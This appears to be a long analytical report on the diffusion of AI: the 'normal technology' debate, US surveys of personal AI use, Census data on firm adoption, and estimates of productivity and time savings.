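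Payroll data provide another way to test whether AI has arrived suddenly. Esposito and Zhang built a model of the economy in which AI becomes 50 percent more efficient and makes it easier to start a business. If the efficiency gain arrives all at once, paid working hours fall by 4.6 percent almost immediately, because firms save labour before they can expand. If it spreads over seven years, hours dip by only about 0.2 percent. American payrolls showed no sharp drop up to early 2026, which is evidence against a sudden gain of that size, but we can't tell from them whether AI is having a gradual effect or none.

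### AI as normal technology

Narayanan and Kapoor compare AI with electricity and argue that its effects will take decades even if its abilities keep growing quickly. They don't predict that AI will stop improving or turn out to be unimportant. They base their argument on four stages between a discovery and its effect on society, each with its own limits.

| Stage | Example | What limits its speed |
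|---|---|---|
| Methods | Language models | Compute and new research ideas |
| Products | A code editor with AI | Making the model reliable enough for the job |
| Early use | People making simple apps for themselves | Learning what the product does well, and changing habits |
| Adaptation | Software tailored to each person | Reorganising firms and changing laws |

The examples are from Narayanan's slides. A breakthrough in methods can happen suddenly, but it speeds up the later stages only where methods were the obstacle.

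Making products is slow where mistakes can do serious harm. AlphaZero learned chess in a few hours by playing against itself, since losing a game did no harm. Self-driving cars improve through a similar loop, in which better technology lets them drive in harder conditions and collect better data. This has taken more than two decades because learning through crashes would be too dangerous. Products for firms face a milder version of the same problem, because much of what staff know is unwritten and a product may have to learn it separately in each organisation.

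The most popular evidence that AI is spreading fast concerns access and curiosity, which come before the harder changes. ChatGPT reached 100 million users in about two months but, by Narayanan and Kapoor's account, had only about 200 million a year later. They distinguish diffusion from deployment, which only makes a product available. They also explain well why AI seems to spread faster than it does. People who came to the internet in the 1990s had years to get used to the idea while prices fell. With AI, each new ability reaches everyone at once, and everyone has to decide straight away whether to use it.

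Adaptation can stall for reasons unrelated to technology. Air traffic control still relies on mid-twentieth-century systems, despite their obvious drawbacks, because replacing them requires many parties to act together. AI may also speed up a step that was not causing the delay. For example, a court case will not finish sooner because lawyers on both sides can produce twice as many documents.

AI spreads most slowly in uses that put lives or livelihoods at risk. Narayanan and Kapoor collected about 50 cases in which software predicts people's behaviour to make decisions about them, in areas such as criminal justice, insurance and child protection. Most relied on simple statistical methods that were decades old. One reason for the slow spread is that a tool can do well in tests and fail in use. The software company Epic made a hospital tool to detect sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to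 infection. It did well in the company's own tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. It had learned to treat a doctor's prescription of antibiotics as a sign of sepsis, which is of little use as an early warning because the doctor has already acted.

Surveys of professionals can hide this caution by combining low-stakes and high-stakes uses in one figure. A majority of American doctors told the American Medical Association that they used AI, but many meant tasks such as transcribing dictation. The share who used a chatbot for help with a diagnosis rose only from 11 percent in 2023 to 12 percent in 2024, though that figure is now old and the tools are much better.

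### AI needs no new wires

The simplest reply to this argument is that anyone with a phone can use AI, whereas electricity required new power lines and PCs had to be bought. *AI is not normal technology*, a critical essay on LessWrong, therefore argues that smartphones and social media are better comparisons.

The survey by Bick and colleagues allows a test of how much free access matters, because the price of equipment mattered much more at home than at work, where employers bought the computers. Outside work, 34 percent of people used generative AI two years after ChatGPT's release, compared with 5 percent who used a computer at home three years after the IBM PC's. At work, the shares were 27 percent for AI and 25 percent for computers. Free access seems to have greatly increased private use but had very little effect on use at work. It also didn't change which workers took up the technology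 first. About 40 percent of workers with a degree used AI at work, compared with about 20 percent of those without, much the same as for computers in 1984.

Heavy use of AI does require new infrastructure, but mostly in data centres. A worker who runs agents all day needs no new equipment on the desk, but depends on data centres that may be waiting for chips or a grid connection.

### AI can help install itself

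People had to redesign factories to make good use of electric motors, but AI can do some of the work of its own adoption. It can write the software that connects it to a firm's records, turn old files into usable data and teach staff how to use it. Jack Clark, a cofounder of Anthropic, gives an example in a May 2026 lecture at Oxford, published as Clark (2026) in *Import AI 458*. He had an AI system find the research papers discussed in ten years of his newsletter, extract the data, draw graphs and save the procedure so that it could repeat it. When he asked for 20 more graphs, it read a few hundred papers and produced them, some from research he had never seen. He estimates that the system reduced weeks of work to minutes.

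His account of Anthropic is better evidence about organisations. He went on leave in November 2025 and returned in late February, after the company had released a new model, Claude Opus 4.6. Some colleagues had stopped writing code and instead managed and checked the model's work. Teams now preferred to hire young people who had grown up with AI and very experienced people who could think of ambitious projects. So a company can reorganise its work within a few months, far faster than factories did around 1900.

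But hardly any other employer has Anthropic's advantages. Its staff build the tool they are adopting, nobody outside has to approve how they use it, and tests can catch many of the mistakes in code. Even at Anthropic, people had to spend more effort checking code as AI wrote more of it. Clark says humans now often slow the systems down.

How far AI can speed up its own adoption depends on how much of the delay is work it can do. Suppose a hospital needs ten years to adopt a system, four for the technical work and six for approvals, contracts and the retraining of staff. If AI makes the technical work ten times as fast, the total is

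4 ÷ 10 + 6 = 6.4 years

Even if the technical work took no time, the total would still be six years. *Recursive technology, non-recursive adoption, and Schumpeterian displacement* (2026) quotes the trading firm Citadel Securities making a similar point, that people wrongly assume adoption of self-improving AI will accelerate just because the technology does. AI may also shorten some of those six years, for instance by preparing the evidence a regulator wants, but it cannot decide for the regulator how much evidence is enough.

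### New firms can replace slow ones

"Schumpeterian displacement" is named after the economist Joseph Schumpeter, who described how new firms drive out old ones. Even if established companies take 20 years to reorganise, AI could spread through the economy sooner, because a company founded today can build its work around AI from the start.

Esposito and Zhang offer a way to judge how fast this works. They divided American firms into those that had employees before 1978, when PCs had just gone on sale, and those that hired their first employees later. By 1998 the newer firms had 42 percent of all jobs. From 1982 to 1998, brand-new firms added an average of 2.8 million jobs a year, while existing firms cut about a million more than they added.

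So new firms can transform an economy, but in this case they took 20 years to account for two fifths of it. Some of that change would have happened without computers, because new firms replace old ones in any period. In the industries most exposed to automation, older firms shrank faster in the early 1980s, but the evidence that newer firms later made up the difference is too imprecise to rely on.

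AI may be increasing the pace. Two studies that Esposito and Zhang cite found 10 to 20 percent more new businesses in industries where AI helps founders most. If the newer firms' share of jobs grew 20 percent faster than it did after 1978, it would reach 42 percent in about 17 years instead of 20. The change could happen faster than this estimate, since a firm that relies on AI agents might take a rival's customers while employing almost nobody. However, official jobs data up to early 2026 showed no extra hiring by new workplaces in the industries most exposed to AI.

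New firms will also displace old ones much faster in some industries than in others. A new software company can win customers in a month, but a new hospital needs buildings, licences and doctors, and a city cannot switch to a start-up's power grid. New firms will therefore speed up AI adoption least in services such as health care and electricity, whose failure would harm society most.

### Jack Clark's case against "normal"

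The journalist Derek Thompson calls the "normal technology" essay one of the wisest pieces of writing about AI, then asks what happens if it is wrong. Clark's lecture explores that possibility. He argues that AI will keep improving because performance has risen fairly predictably with investment, and companies have already committed hundreds of billions of dollars. He thinks an AI system that can develop its own successor could arrive within two years. He also thinks earlier technologies are a poor guide to its effects, because none of them could do anything comparable. He says Anthropic feels more like a company of 40,000 people than one of 4,000, and challenges his audience to explain how the world could stay normal.

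Much of this is compatible with slow diffusion. Self-improvement would speed up progress in methods, the first of the four stages, but Narayanan and Kapoor reply that a better design cannot remove obstacles outside the system. Clark also complains that much of the world is in denial about what today's AI can do. People who are ignoring a technology are not adopting it quickly, so his complaint fits poorly with a prediction of imminent upheaval. He also has an interest in the success of the company he describes.

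Clark's better argument is that AI could spread without existing firms adopting it. Electricity spread through factories as their owners decided whether to fit it into their operations. Clark predicts that by November 2027 there will be autonomous companies with revenues of tens of millions of dollars. Such a company would have no staff to retrain or old procedures to change, and it would compete with established firms. Past adoption curves include no companies like this, so they cannot show that AI would spread slowly through them. Narayanan and Kapoor concede in a footnote that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this is more likely if AI becomes able to improve itself.

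If such companies appear on schedule and win customers from ordinary firms, the electrification of factories will no longer be a useful guide to how fast AI spreads through much of the private economy. It would remain a better guide for medicine, courts and power supply, where even a company run entirely by AI would need permission to operate.

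## How many people use AI in daily life, and how often?

Several surveys in 2026 measured how many Americans use AI, and some also measured how often. Their results appear to conflict, with the share who use AI ranging from 49 to 75 percent.

The lowest figure comes from the Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026*, which reports that 49 percent of adults ever use chatbots such as ChatGPT, Gemini or Copilot (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026). Epoch AI and the polling company Ipsos instead asked people which AI services on a list they had used in the past week, and 50 percent of adults picked at least one (Ipsos, 2026). When Epoch AI and Ipsos polled again in the summer, near-daily use had more than doubled (Edelman, *Near-daily AI use among US adults has more than doubled*).

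Other surveys found more users. Edison Research at SSRS (2026), which tracks media habits, recorded a rise in weekly use from 52 to 65 percent in three months. An Elon University poll in May, described in *Human Purpose in Peril* (Rainie and Anderson, 2026), also found 65 percent. Verasight's *Americans have embraced AI quicker than television and cell phones* (2026) puts monthly use at 64 percent. The highest figure, 75 percent, is the share who have ever used generative AI. It comes from CCIA, a trade association of technology companies, and appears in *New CCIA Study Finds Three in Four Americans Have Used Generative AI* (Wham, 2026).

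| Survey | Date | Sample | Use it measured | Share of adults | Daily or nearly daily |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verasight | Dec 2025 to Jan 2026 | US adults | AI tools in the past month | 64% | – |
| Gottfried and colleagues (Pew) | Feb 17–23 | 5,119, random panel | Ever uses chatbots | 49% | 24% |
| Ipsos, with Epoch AI | early March | 2,021, random panel | Listed AI services in the past week | 50% | 8% (6 or 7 days) |
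| Edison Research at SSRS | Feb, then May | Random panel | Any chatbot, weekly | 52%, then 65% | – |
| Rainie and Anderson (Elon) | May 14–18 | US adults | Language models in the past week | 65% | – |
| Stanford Digital Economy Lab | May | Several surveys | Generative AI at work or at home | 62% | about 16% |
| Edelman (Epoch AI and Ipsos) | Summer | US adults | Days of use in a week | – | 19% (6 or 7 days) |
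| Wham (CCIA) | Up to Nov | 18,000 over eight polls since 2024 | Has ever used generative AI | 75% | 30% |

The surveys disagree partly because they were conducted at different times and asked different questions. CCIA counts someone who tried ChatGPT only once, in 2023, as a user. Pew does not, because since 2026 it has counted people who "ever use" a chatbot instead of those who have "ever used" one. Nearly 90 percent of the users in Stanford's figure, or about 55 percent of adults, use AI every week.

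### Why daily use differs threefold

The figures for daily use are harder to reconcile. Pew found 24 percent in late February, and Epoch AI and Ipsos found 8 percent about two weeks later.

Pew asked about people's habits, whereas Epoch AI and Ipsos asked on how many days they had used AI in the past week. A worker who uses it from Monday to Friday would probably call that daily, but falls short of six days. Among weekly users in March, 34 percent had used AI on one day, 49 percent on two to five days and 16 percent on six or seven. If the middle group were spread evenly over two, three, four and five days, about 12 percent of users would have used it on exactly five. Adding them gives

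0.50 × (16% + 12%) = 14% of adults

The remaining 10-point gap is probably mostly due to people who think of themselves as daily users but skip more days than they realise. The count of days is the better guide to actual use, because people can remember last week more easily than they can estimate an average week.

The same arithmetic makes Epoch AI's newest poll hard to compare with the earlier ones. Epoch AI's *Polling on AI usage* (2026) describes a survey of 2,015 adults on October 9–11 in which the highest option was "5 or more days". If the March poll had offered that option, the top group might have been 14 percent of adults instead of 8, even if nobody had used AI more. The October poll also asked about the "past 7 days" instead of the "past week", which some people may take to mean the time since Monday. It is the first in a monthly series, so it will be more useful to compare with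 later polls than with earlier ones.

### Random panels and volunteers

Pew recruits its panel by writing to randomly chosen home addresses, and the panel behind the Epoch AI polls is recruited in much the same way. This gives people with no interest in technology a chance of taking part. Morning Consult, which ran the CCIA polls, relies mostly on people who have signed up to take surveys online. These volunteers are likely to be more comfortable with new software than people who never signed up, and so to use AI more.

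Random selection doesn't guarantee a typical sample, because most people decline. For Pew, 12 percent of households answered the recruitment survey, 74 percent of those invited agreed to join, 40 percent of those who joined were still active, and 87 percent of the panellists it contacted in February responded:

0.12 × 0.74 × 0.40 × 0.87 ≈ 3%

Pew corrects for differences in age, education, frequency of internet use and many other characteristics, but it cannot do so for attitudes to AI that also affect whether people answer surveys.

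Survey results also depend on how the question defines AI. A few weeks after Verasight's survey, Pew found that the share of people who had "ever" used chatbots was 15 points lower than Verasight's monthly figure, even though Pew's share should include everyone who used a chatbot in the past month. Verasight asked about "AI tools", which can include much more than chatbots, and differences between the two samples may explain the rest of the gap.

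Some surveys measure AI use by household instead of by person. *How many Americans are using AI* (USAFacts, 2026) reports that in a June 2025 Census Bureau survey, 57 percent of adults said someone in their household had used AI in the past two months. People who have never used AI could truthfully say yes if someone they live with had used it.

### Was there a surge in spring 2026?

If SSRS is right, the share of American adults who use AI weekly rose 13 percentage points between February and May, or about 36 million people. Part of that rise may come from a change to the survey. PPC Land's *65% of Americans now use AI weekly* (2026) reports that SSRS added Meta AI to its list of products on March 10, and that 14 percent of adults were using it weekly by May. People who used only Meta AI therefore counted as non-users in February and as users in May. This is unlikely to explain the whole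 rise, because many Meta AI users also use ChatGPT or Gemini, and use of Anthropic's Claude more than doubled over the same period.

The rise in near-daily use from 8 to 19 percent is too large to be sampling error. With about 2,000 people in each poll, chance would usually change the difference by no more than two or three points. If 65 percent of adults were weekly users by then, 29 percent of those users used AI nearly every day, up from 16 percent in March. So AI was gaining new users while existing ones used it more.

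Ipsos's own consumer tracker appears to contradict this. Ipsos' *Generative AI use is getting more mainstream in America* (2026) reports that the share using AI tools "often" or "sometimes" had not changed since November 2025, at just under six in ten. But the share answering "often" rose from 17 to 24 percent, while the share answering "never" fell from 26 to 17. Taking the combined figure as 58 percent, the four answers changed like this:

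| | November 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Often | 17% | 24% |
| Sometimes | 41% | 34% |
| Rarely | 16% | 25% |
| Never | 26% | 17% |

So use grew at both ends even though the total stayed flat. Some occasional users probably became frequent ones, and some people who had avoided AI began to try it. The tracker also surveys only people familiar with AI tools. As more people become familiar with them, beginners join the group and hold down its average, even if existing members use AI more.

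The use of AI for writing has grown more slowly. YouGov's *Who uses AI to write?* reports that the share of Americans who use AI for writing at least weekly rose from 12 to 17 percent in about a year, while 51 percent still never use it to write. Together, the surveys make it very likely that AI use grew substantially in 2026, but the evidence that near-daily use doubles every few months comes from just two polls.

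### What people use it for

Looking things up is the most common use. Of the weekly users in the March poll, 80 percent had used AI at some point to find information or get recommendations, 59 percent to write or edit, 55 percent for advice or learning, and 53 percent to come up with ideas. Fewer had used it for technical work (37 percent) or for friendship or companionship (10 percent). Only 9 percent had used an agent that completed tasks on its own, so a small minority accounted for the heavy agent use that strains AI companies' chips.

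Sixty-two percent of AI users said they did only one or two quick tasks with it on the day they used it most in the past week. Another 32 percent said they used it several times that day, and 6 percent said they used it repeatedly or relied on it heavily throughout the day.

Pew's figures look smaller because they cover all adults. About four in ten adults use chatbots to search for information, and 38 percent of employed adults use them for work. Only 13 percent of all adults get news from them. Ten percent use them for emotional support, though the figure is 20 percent among adults under 30.

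AI has rarely replaced a paid professional. In the Census Bureau's mid-2025 survey, 4.5 percent of adults said their household had used AI instead of hiring someone. Most household use at the time replaced a web search or the user's own effort. The 4.5 percent figure may well be higher now.

### Who does not use it

AI use varies most by age. The first column below comes from Gottfried and colleagues, and the second from Pew Research Center's *1 in 3 adults under 50 say they use AI chatbots daily* (2026), which draws on the same survey.

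| Age | Ever uses chatbots | Uses them daily |
|---|---|---|
| 18–29 | 66% | 31% |
| 30–49 | 61% | 34% |
| 50–64 | 42% | 19% |
| 65 and over | 23% | 7% |

People in their thirties and forties are slightly more likely than younger adults to use chatbots every day, perhaps because more of them have office jobs. Sixty-six percent of upper-income adults use chatbots, compared with 41 percent of lower-income adults. Asian Americans use them far more than other ethnic groups, even after allowing for age, income, education and sex. Men and women are now about equally likely to use chatbots, after an 11-point gap in 2024, but more men use them daily. Usage hardly differs between Republicans and Democrats.

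Six in ten people who don't use chatbots told Pew that lack of interest was a major reason, and fewer than a third said the same of not knowing how. Five percent of non-users thought it highly likely that they would start in the next 12 months, and 16 percent thought it somewhat likely. If all of them started, no other non-users did, and no current users stopped, the share using chatbots would rise from 49 percent to about 60 percent by February 2027 (49 + 0.21 × 51). Non-users may be wrong about whether they will start, however, particularly if their employer or favourite app introduces a chatbot.

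The gaps between groups are closing by some measures and widening by others. Surveys by NORC, a research organisation, found that in 2025 the biggest gains came among people with less education. But *The Household Impact of Generative AI* (Blank, Schubert and Zhang, 2026), a study of web browsing records, describes a widening divide. The share of high-income households that had tried ChatGPT rose from 12.0 to 20.3 percent during 2024, while the share of low-income households rose from 7.1 to 13.3 percent. The gap widened from 5 to 7 percentage points, but the ratio between the two shares fell from 1.7 to 1.5. When adoption follows an S-shaped curve, the gap in points usually widens early on, even if the slower group is following the same path a year or two behind. The age gap is more worrying on this evidence, because young households stayed more than twice as likely as old ones to have tried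 ChatGPT.

### AI that people meet without choosing it

Google and other search engines now put AI-written summaries above their results. Pew found that 60 percent of adults read them and another 10 percent weren't sure. Since 49 percent use chatbots, at least 11 percent of adults read AI summaries without using a chatbot.

These summaries also make counts of AI users less clear, because people who have only seen a summary may be counted as users. In the March poll, respondents who said they had used Google Gemini could give several answers to a follow-up question about how. Some 47 percent had seen a summary in ordinary search results, 39 percent had used the Gemini app or website, and 32 percent had used Gemini inside another product, such as Gmail. Even if no one gave both of the last two answers, at least a fifth of these users had only seen a summary.

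Other kinds of AI are even easier to overlook. About a third of American adults have a smart speaker, and 18 percent have a doorbell with AI features. In Pew's survey, 36 percent said they interact with AI at least several times a day, more than twice the share who use chatbots that often. The figure was already 28 percent in December 2022, within weeks of ChatGPT's release, so many people must have had other products in mind. Even this broader question misses AI that people don't recognise, and the Stanford Digital Economy Lab warns that surveys may leave out tools built into other software, such as spellcheckers.

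### What households do with the time

Browsing records avoid errors of memory. Blank and colleagues used data on more than 200,000 American households that let the company Comscore track their home computers between 2021 and 2024. By the end of that period, 16 percent had tried ChatGPT on those computers. ChatGPT took up 0.4 percent of all browsing time, or about a minute and a half of each hour of browsing in the households that had tried it.

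Blank and colleagues used browsing data from 2021, before ChatGPT existed, to measure how much time each household spent on sites such as Wikipedia and homework sites, where a chatbot could help with at least four of the five main activities. Households that spent more time on these sites were more likely to take up ChatGPT later. The study compared how these households' browsing changed between 2022 and 2024 with the change in other households of similar age and income in the same area, and attributed the difference to ChatGPT. Simply comparing users with non-users would have been misleading, because someone who has just lost a job, for example, may start using ChatGPT and also browse differently for other reasons.

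By this method, starting to use ChatGPT multiplied the time people spent on leisure sites by about 4.5. Time on productive sites, which include education, job hunting and shopping sites, did not change, even counting time spent on ChatGPT. Yet people used ChatGPT mostly alongside productive activities.

Households' productive time online stayed level while their total time online rose, so the records don't show them finishing chores sooner and watching videos with the time they saved. Blank and colleagues infer the saving from a model. They used rainy weather to estimate how households divide extra time online, and found that ChatGPT users spent less of it on productive sites than the model would predict if those tasks had not become quicker. They calculate that ChatGPT made productive online tasks 76 to 176 percent more efficient.

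That is a large gain to infer from small changes in browsing. A rough calculation from the study's coefficients puts the increase in leisure browsing between almost nothing and 20-fold. Other changes in a household could also be mistaken for the effect of ChatGPT. For example, a family with a teenager in 2021 would have spent many hours on homework sites, then shifted towards leisure when the teenager left school. The timing makes this explanation less likely, because leisure browsing rose most clearly in 2024, when ChatGPT use also took off. But the data exclude phones and offline activities, so some of the extra leisure may have moved to the computer from the television or the phone.

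### Rich and poor countries

AI use varies much more between countries than between American households. Bengio and colleagues reported in February 2026 that more than half the population used AI in some countries, while adoption was probably still below 10 percent across much of Africa, Asia and Latin America.

More detailed figures come from Anthropic's records of its chatbot, Claude. Appel, McCrory and colleagues (2025), in *The Anthropic Economic Index report*, analysed a million conversations from more than 150 countries and calculated an index for each:

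index = share of all Claude use ÷ share of the working-age population

A country scores 1 if its people use Claude exactly as much as their numbers would suggest.

| Country | Index, August 2025 |
|---|---|
| Israel | 7.0 |
| Singapore | 4.6 |
| Australia | 4.1 |
| South Korea | 3.7 |
| Canada | 2.9 |
| Indonesia | 0.36 |
| India | 0.27 |
| Nigeria | 0.2 |

Use per working-age person was about 23 times as high in Singapore as in Nigeria. This rate closely follows national income. India still had the second-largest share of total use, at 7.2 percent, because of its large population.

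The index measures how much people use Claude, not how many people use AI. A programmer who uses Claude all day adds far more to it than a student who asks one question a week. Coding made up over half of Claude use in India, compared with about a third worldwide, so a few software workers may account for much of the Indian figure. ChatGPT has many more casual users, so its use could be spread more evenly.

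The cost of running chatbots is unlikely to explain most of the gap, since basic chat costs only about $7 per user a year to provide. Poor internet access, weaker chatbot performance in local languages and a shortage of office jobs are more plausible reasons, and cheaper tokens would do little to fix them. AI could therefore become indispensable to daily life in Singapore while most Nigerians still rarely use it.

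### Frequent use and dependence

The surveys put some limits on how many individuals could depend on chatbots, though frequent use doesn't prove dependence. In May 2026, SSRS found that 35 percent of American adults hadn't used one in the past week, so they could evidently do without one for that long. Most people who used AI in March used it for only one or two quick tasks on their busiest day, and they could probably have used a search engine instead. The 6 percent of users who relied on it heavily were about 3 percent of all adults, close to the 4 percent who told Pew they use chatbots "almost constantly". Dependence is most likely in this small group, which may well have grown since. These limits don't apply to AI that banks, hospitals or power companies use out of public view.

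Many more people worry about their own habits. In Rainie and Anderson's poll, 39 percent of users said they were growing too dependent on AI for answers instead of thinking for themselves, and 51 percent felt at least some of the time that they were being lazy or taking easy shortcuts. These answers are a reason to look for lost skills, but they don't show that anyone has lost them. A student may feel guilty about using AI for an essay she could still write well herself, and an accountant may not notice that he can no longer find an error unaided. To measure lost skills, a researcher would have to compare people's work without AI with what they could do before they started using it.

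## How far have employers built AI into their work, and does it raise output?

An office worker can use a chatbot every day without her employer changing its staffing, procedures or products. The best evidence on how far employers themselves rely on AI comes from the US Census Bureau, which surveys businesses every two weeks. In November 2025 it began asking which parts of each business used AI, what workers did with it and how it had affected jobs.

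### What firms use AI for

In *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, Bonney, Breaux and colleagues (2026) found from the answers for November 2025 to January 2026 that 18 percent of firms used AI in at least one business function. Of those firms, 57 percent used it in three functions or fewer. The most common uses were in sales and marketing (52 percent of firms with AI), strategy and business development (45 percent) and information technology (41 percent). Firms were least likely to use AI in production, distribution and purchasing, where a breakdown would most disrupt the supply of goods to customers.

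Workers used AI for their tasks in 23 percent of firms, so staff at some firms use it even though the business reports no use of its own. The most common tasks were writing or editing (85 percent), searching for information or technical help (50 percent) and analysing documents (47 percent).

Among firms that use AI, 66 percent said they used it only to assist people with tasks. Of the firms that had replaced tasks with AI, 71 percent had replaced only a small number, according to Bonney and colleagues. Only 2 percent of firms said AI had reduced their employment. The economist Tabarrok (2026) points out in *AI and Employment* that 2.3 percent said AI had increased it, and that the answers were much the same two years earlier, when about 5 percent of firms used AI.

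Firms that used AI in more functions, and invested more in changing their operations, were more likely to report job cuts. After allowing for these differences, Bonney and colleagues found no significant link between job cuts and workers' use of AI for individual tasks. This suggests that firms cut jobs when they reorganise rather than when their staff start using chatbots. But firms that already planned to shrink may have invested more in AI.

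About 117,000 businesses answered the survey, roughly 10 percent of those asked. Businesses enthusiastic about AI may have been more likely to reply, but the risk of this is smaller than in a poll only about AI because the survey also covers revenue, prices and staffing.

### Counting firms or counting workers

The 18 percent figure counts a corner shop and a national supermarket chain equally. When Bonney and colleagues weighted each firm by its number of employees, the figure rose to 32 percent.

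Suppose a town has nine shops with five employees each and one factory with 55 employees, and only the factory uses AI. One firm in ten uses AI, so the unweighted figure is 10 percent. But the factory employs 55 of the town's 100 workers, so the employment-weighted figure is 55 percent. Employment weighting counts everyone who works for an employer that uses AI, so the figure would still be 55 percent if only two people in the factory used it themselves.

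Weighting by employment makes a large difference in the United States because a small share of firms employs most of the workers, and these large firms are the most likely to use AI. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) reports that firms with at least 250 employees are 0.9 percent of all firms but have 56 percent of the jobs.

Allen compares the Census figure of 18 percent with a Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta survey of senior business leaders, which implies that 78 percent of American workers were at firms using AI in November 2025. Allen thinks the gap probably comes mostly from the different mix of firms in each survey and the way each counts them. Yet weighting by employment raises the Census figure only to 32 percent, which leaves a gap of 46 points. Executives may count minor uses that Census respondents leave out, and they may feel pressure to report that their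 firm uses AI. About a tenth of Census respondents said they didn't know whether their firm used it. The true share is probably between 32 and 78 percent, depending on how minor a use one counts.

### The older question and the apparent slump

Until November 2025, the Census Bureau asked businesses whether they had used AI "in producing goods or services" in the previous two weeks. A furniture maker that wrote its advertisements with ChatGPT could truthfully have answered no. European data give an idea of how much the question missed. In the St. Louis Fed's *Measuring AI Adoption among Firms* (2026), the share of European firms using AI for any purpose is on average five times the share using it in production.

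The Census Bureau then changed the wording to "any of its business functions", and the measured rate of AI use jumped from about 10 to 17 percent without any sudden change in what firms did. The new question may still miss some use, because it gives only a few examples of AI, whereas the European survey lists eight kinds of AI technology. If the European pattern holds in the United States, about 34 percent of American firms were already using AI for some purpose in early 2025.

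Answers to the old question also suggested that firms were giving up AI. The Economist's *Investors bet on AI boom*, published in November 2025, used them to estimate that the employment-weighted share had fallen by a percentage point to 11 percent. Use had fallen sharply at firms with more than 250 employees, and the magazine concluded that demand for AI looked surprisingly weak. Its other evidence included a survey in which the share of Americans using generative AI at work dropped from 46 to 37 percent between June and September.

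The narrow wording explains why the Census figure was low, but not why it fell, since firms had been answering the same question for two years. The fall may be partly due to chance. Only about 440 of the roughly 20,000 responses to each survey, or about 2 percent, come from firms with 250 or more employees, and an estimate based on so few firms can easily be three percentage points too high or too low. Some large firms may also have dropped trial projects that disappointed them.

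The fall did not continue. *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”* (Willison, 2026) shows, using rolling averages of six surveys, that AI use among large firms rose from about 30 percent in February 2026 to 41 percent in early October. Among firms with fewer than 50 employees, it had reached 21 to 24 percent.

The share of all firms using AI rose from 17.3 percent in mid-November 2025 to 24.6 percent in early October 2026, and was 25.0 percent in the two weeks to November 1, according to Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*. The last figure comes from a question that had been reworded again. After an executive order in September, the Census Bureau began asking firms whether they use "Super Intelligence or SI", and explaining that this was formerly called AI. The measured rate fell only from 24.6 to 24.2 percent when the wording changed, so the new term doesn't seem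 to have confused many people.

### How much use goes on inside organisations

Payment records give a much higher figure than the Census. According to Benaich's *AI adoption in 2026* (2026), the payments company Ramp found that 55.9 percent of the businesses in its data paid for an AI product in September 2026. The St. Louis Fed's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) describes this as more than half of all businesses, which overstates the finding because the data cover only Ramp's sample. A business counts even if it pays for only one small subscription, but payment records miss staff who use free chatbots.

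OpenAI's own records are more useful for judging how deeply employers use AI. In *How Organizations Use AI*, Chatterji, Holtz and colleagues (2026) studied ChatGPT Enterprise, the version that organisations buy for their staff. The number of tokens it generated rose sevenfold between June 2025 and March 2026. Organisations that had joined by June 2025 increased their use about fourfold, which accounts for about half of the total growth.

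So about half the growth came from organisations that a survey would already have counted as AI users. But part of the increase may reflect longer answers, because the study measured text generated rather than work completed. All five researchers are employees or paid contractors of OpenAI, which has an interest in the result. They also found that use was spread across departments and that early-career workers sent many more messages than senior staff. If juniors leave more of their work to AI, they may miss practice their seniors had.

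Regular use of AI at work is still far from universal. *Polls show how AI is changing the workplace* (Chalfant, 2026) cites a Gallup study in which 28 percent of American employees said they use AI at least weekly and 54 percent said they had not used it at work. At most 46 percent, then, have ever used it at work, close to the 45 percent who used generative AI for their jobs in spring 2026.

Epoch AI's *AI is a common workplace tool* (2026) reports on a March 2026 poll with Ipsos, in which half of the employed people who had used AI in the past week used it at least as much for work as for personal tasks. Of that half, 27 percent said AI had replaced some of their tasks, and 21 percent said they had taken on new ones because of it. Both figures are much larger than the share of firms reporting job losses, because a worker can hand several tasks to AI and still have a full week's work.

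Employers' decisions seem to affect how much people use AI for work. Among employed AI users, 76 percent of those with a subscription from their employer used AI at least as much for work as for personal tasks, compared with 38 percent of those on free versions. Some of this difference may come from keen users who asked their employers for a subscription.

AI use in health care, an essential service, is close to average. In the two weeks to November 1, 25.3 percent of health care and social assistance businesses used AI, compared with 25.0 percent of all businesses. Nursing homes and other residential care used it at about half the rate of doctors' offices and other outpatient services. Like the American Medical Association's survey of doctors, these figures do not distinguish between using AI for note-taking and using it for treatment decisions.

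### From one task to the whole economy

Experiments usually find that AI makes people considerably more productive at particular tasks. *AI and jobs* (Del Rio-Chanona, Ernst and colleagues, 2025), a review of this research, reports productivity gains of 20 to 60 percent in controlled trials, which often take place outside people's normal jobs. The gains were 15 to 30 percent in field experiments, where people use AI in their real jobs. Studies of firms that introduced AI without an experiment generally found smaller gains. More than 70 percent of the experiments used simple, well-defined tasks, so the averages are probably too high for ordinary jobs. But most of the research predates the capable agents of 2026.

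A 25 percent gain on one task becomes much smaller when averaged over the whole economy. A worker who spends ten hours of a 40-hour week writing reports might finish the same reports in eight hours with AI. The writing takes 20 percent less time, so output per hour of writing rises by 25 percent. But writing is only a quarter of the job, so the worker saves two hours out of 40, or 5 percent of the week.

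Many other people don't use AI at all. If 43 percent of workers use it and each saves as much as this one, the saving for the whole workforce is

share of workers × share of their hours × time saved per hour

0.43 × 0.25 × 0.20 ≈ 2.2%

The total could grow a great deal if people used AI for more of their work:

| | Workers using AI | Share of their hours | Time saved in those hours | Saving across all work |
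|---|---|---|---|---|
| The example | 43% | 25% | 20% | 2.2% |
| Everyone uses AI in the same way | 100% | 25% | 20% | 5% |
| Everyone uses it for half their work | 100% | 50% | 20% | 10% |
| It also saves half the time | 100% | 50% | 50% | 25% |

Getting the remaining 57 percent of workers to use AI would therefore add less than three percentage points. Most of the potential gain comes from using AI for more of each job and saving more time with each use. Agents could do both if they became reliable enough to complete whole jobs. Saving 25 percent of total working time would let the same workforce produce a third more.

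The multiplication also leaves out effects beyond the individual worker. A report finished two hours sooner may still sit on a manager's desk until Friday. But if the whole firm speeds up, it might offer a service that was too expensive before, and a count of hours saved would not include that service's value.

### Time saved in Europe and the United States

Surveys of workers give total time savings close to the one in the example. *Mind the Gap* (Bick, Blandin and colleagues, 2026), presented at a Brookings conference that spring, surveyed workers in the United States and six European countries. In January and February 2026, 43 percent of American workers used generative AI for their jobs, compared with 32 percent of Europeans. Users estimated how much time it had saved them in the past week. With non-users counted as saving nothing, the savings came to 2.3 percent of all working time in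 the United States and between 1.0 and 1.8 percent in the European countries.

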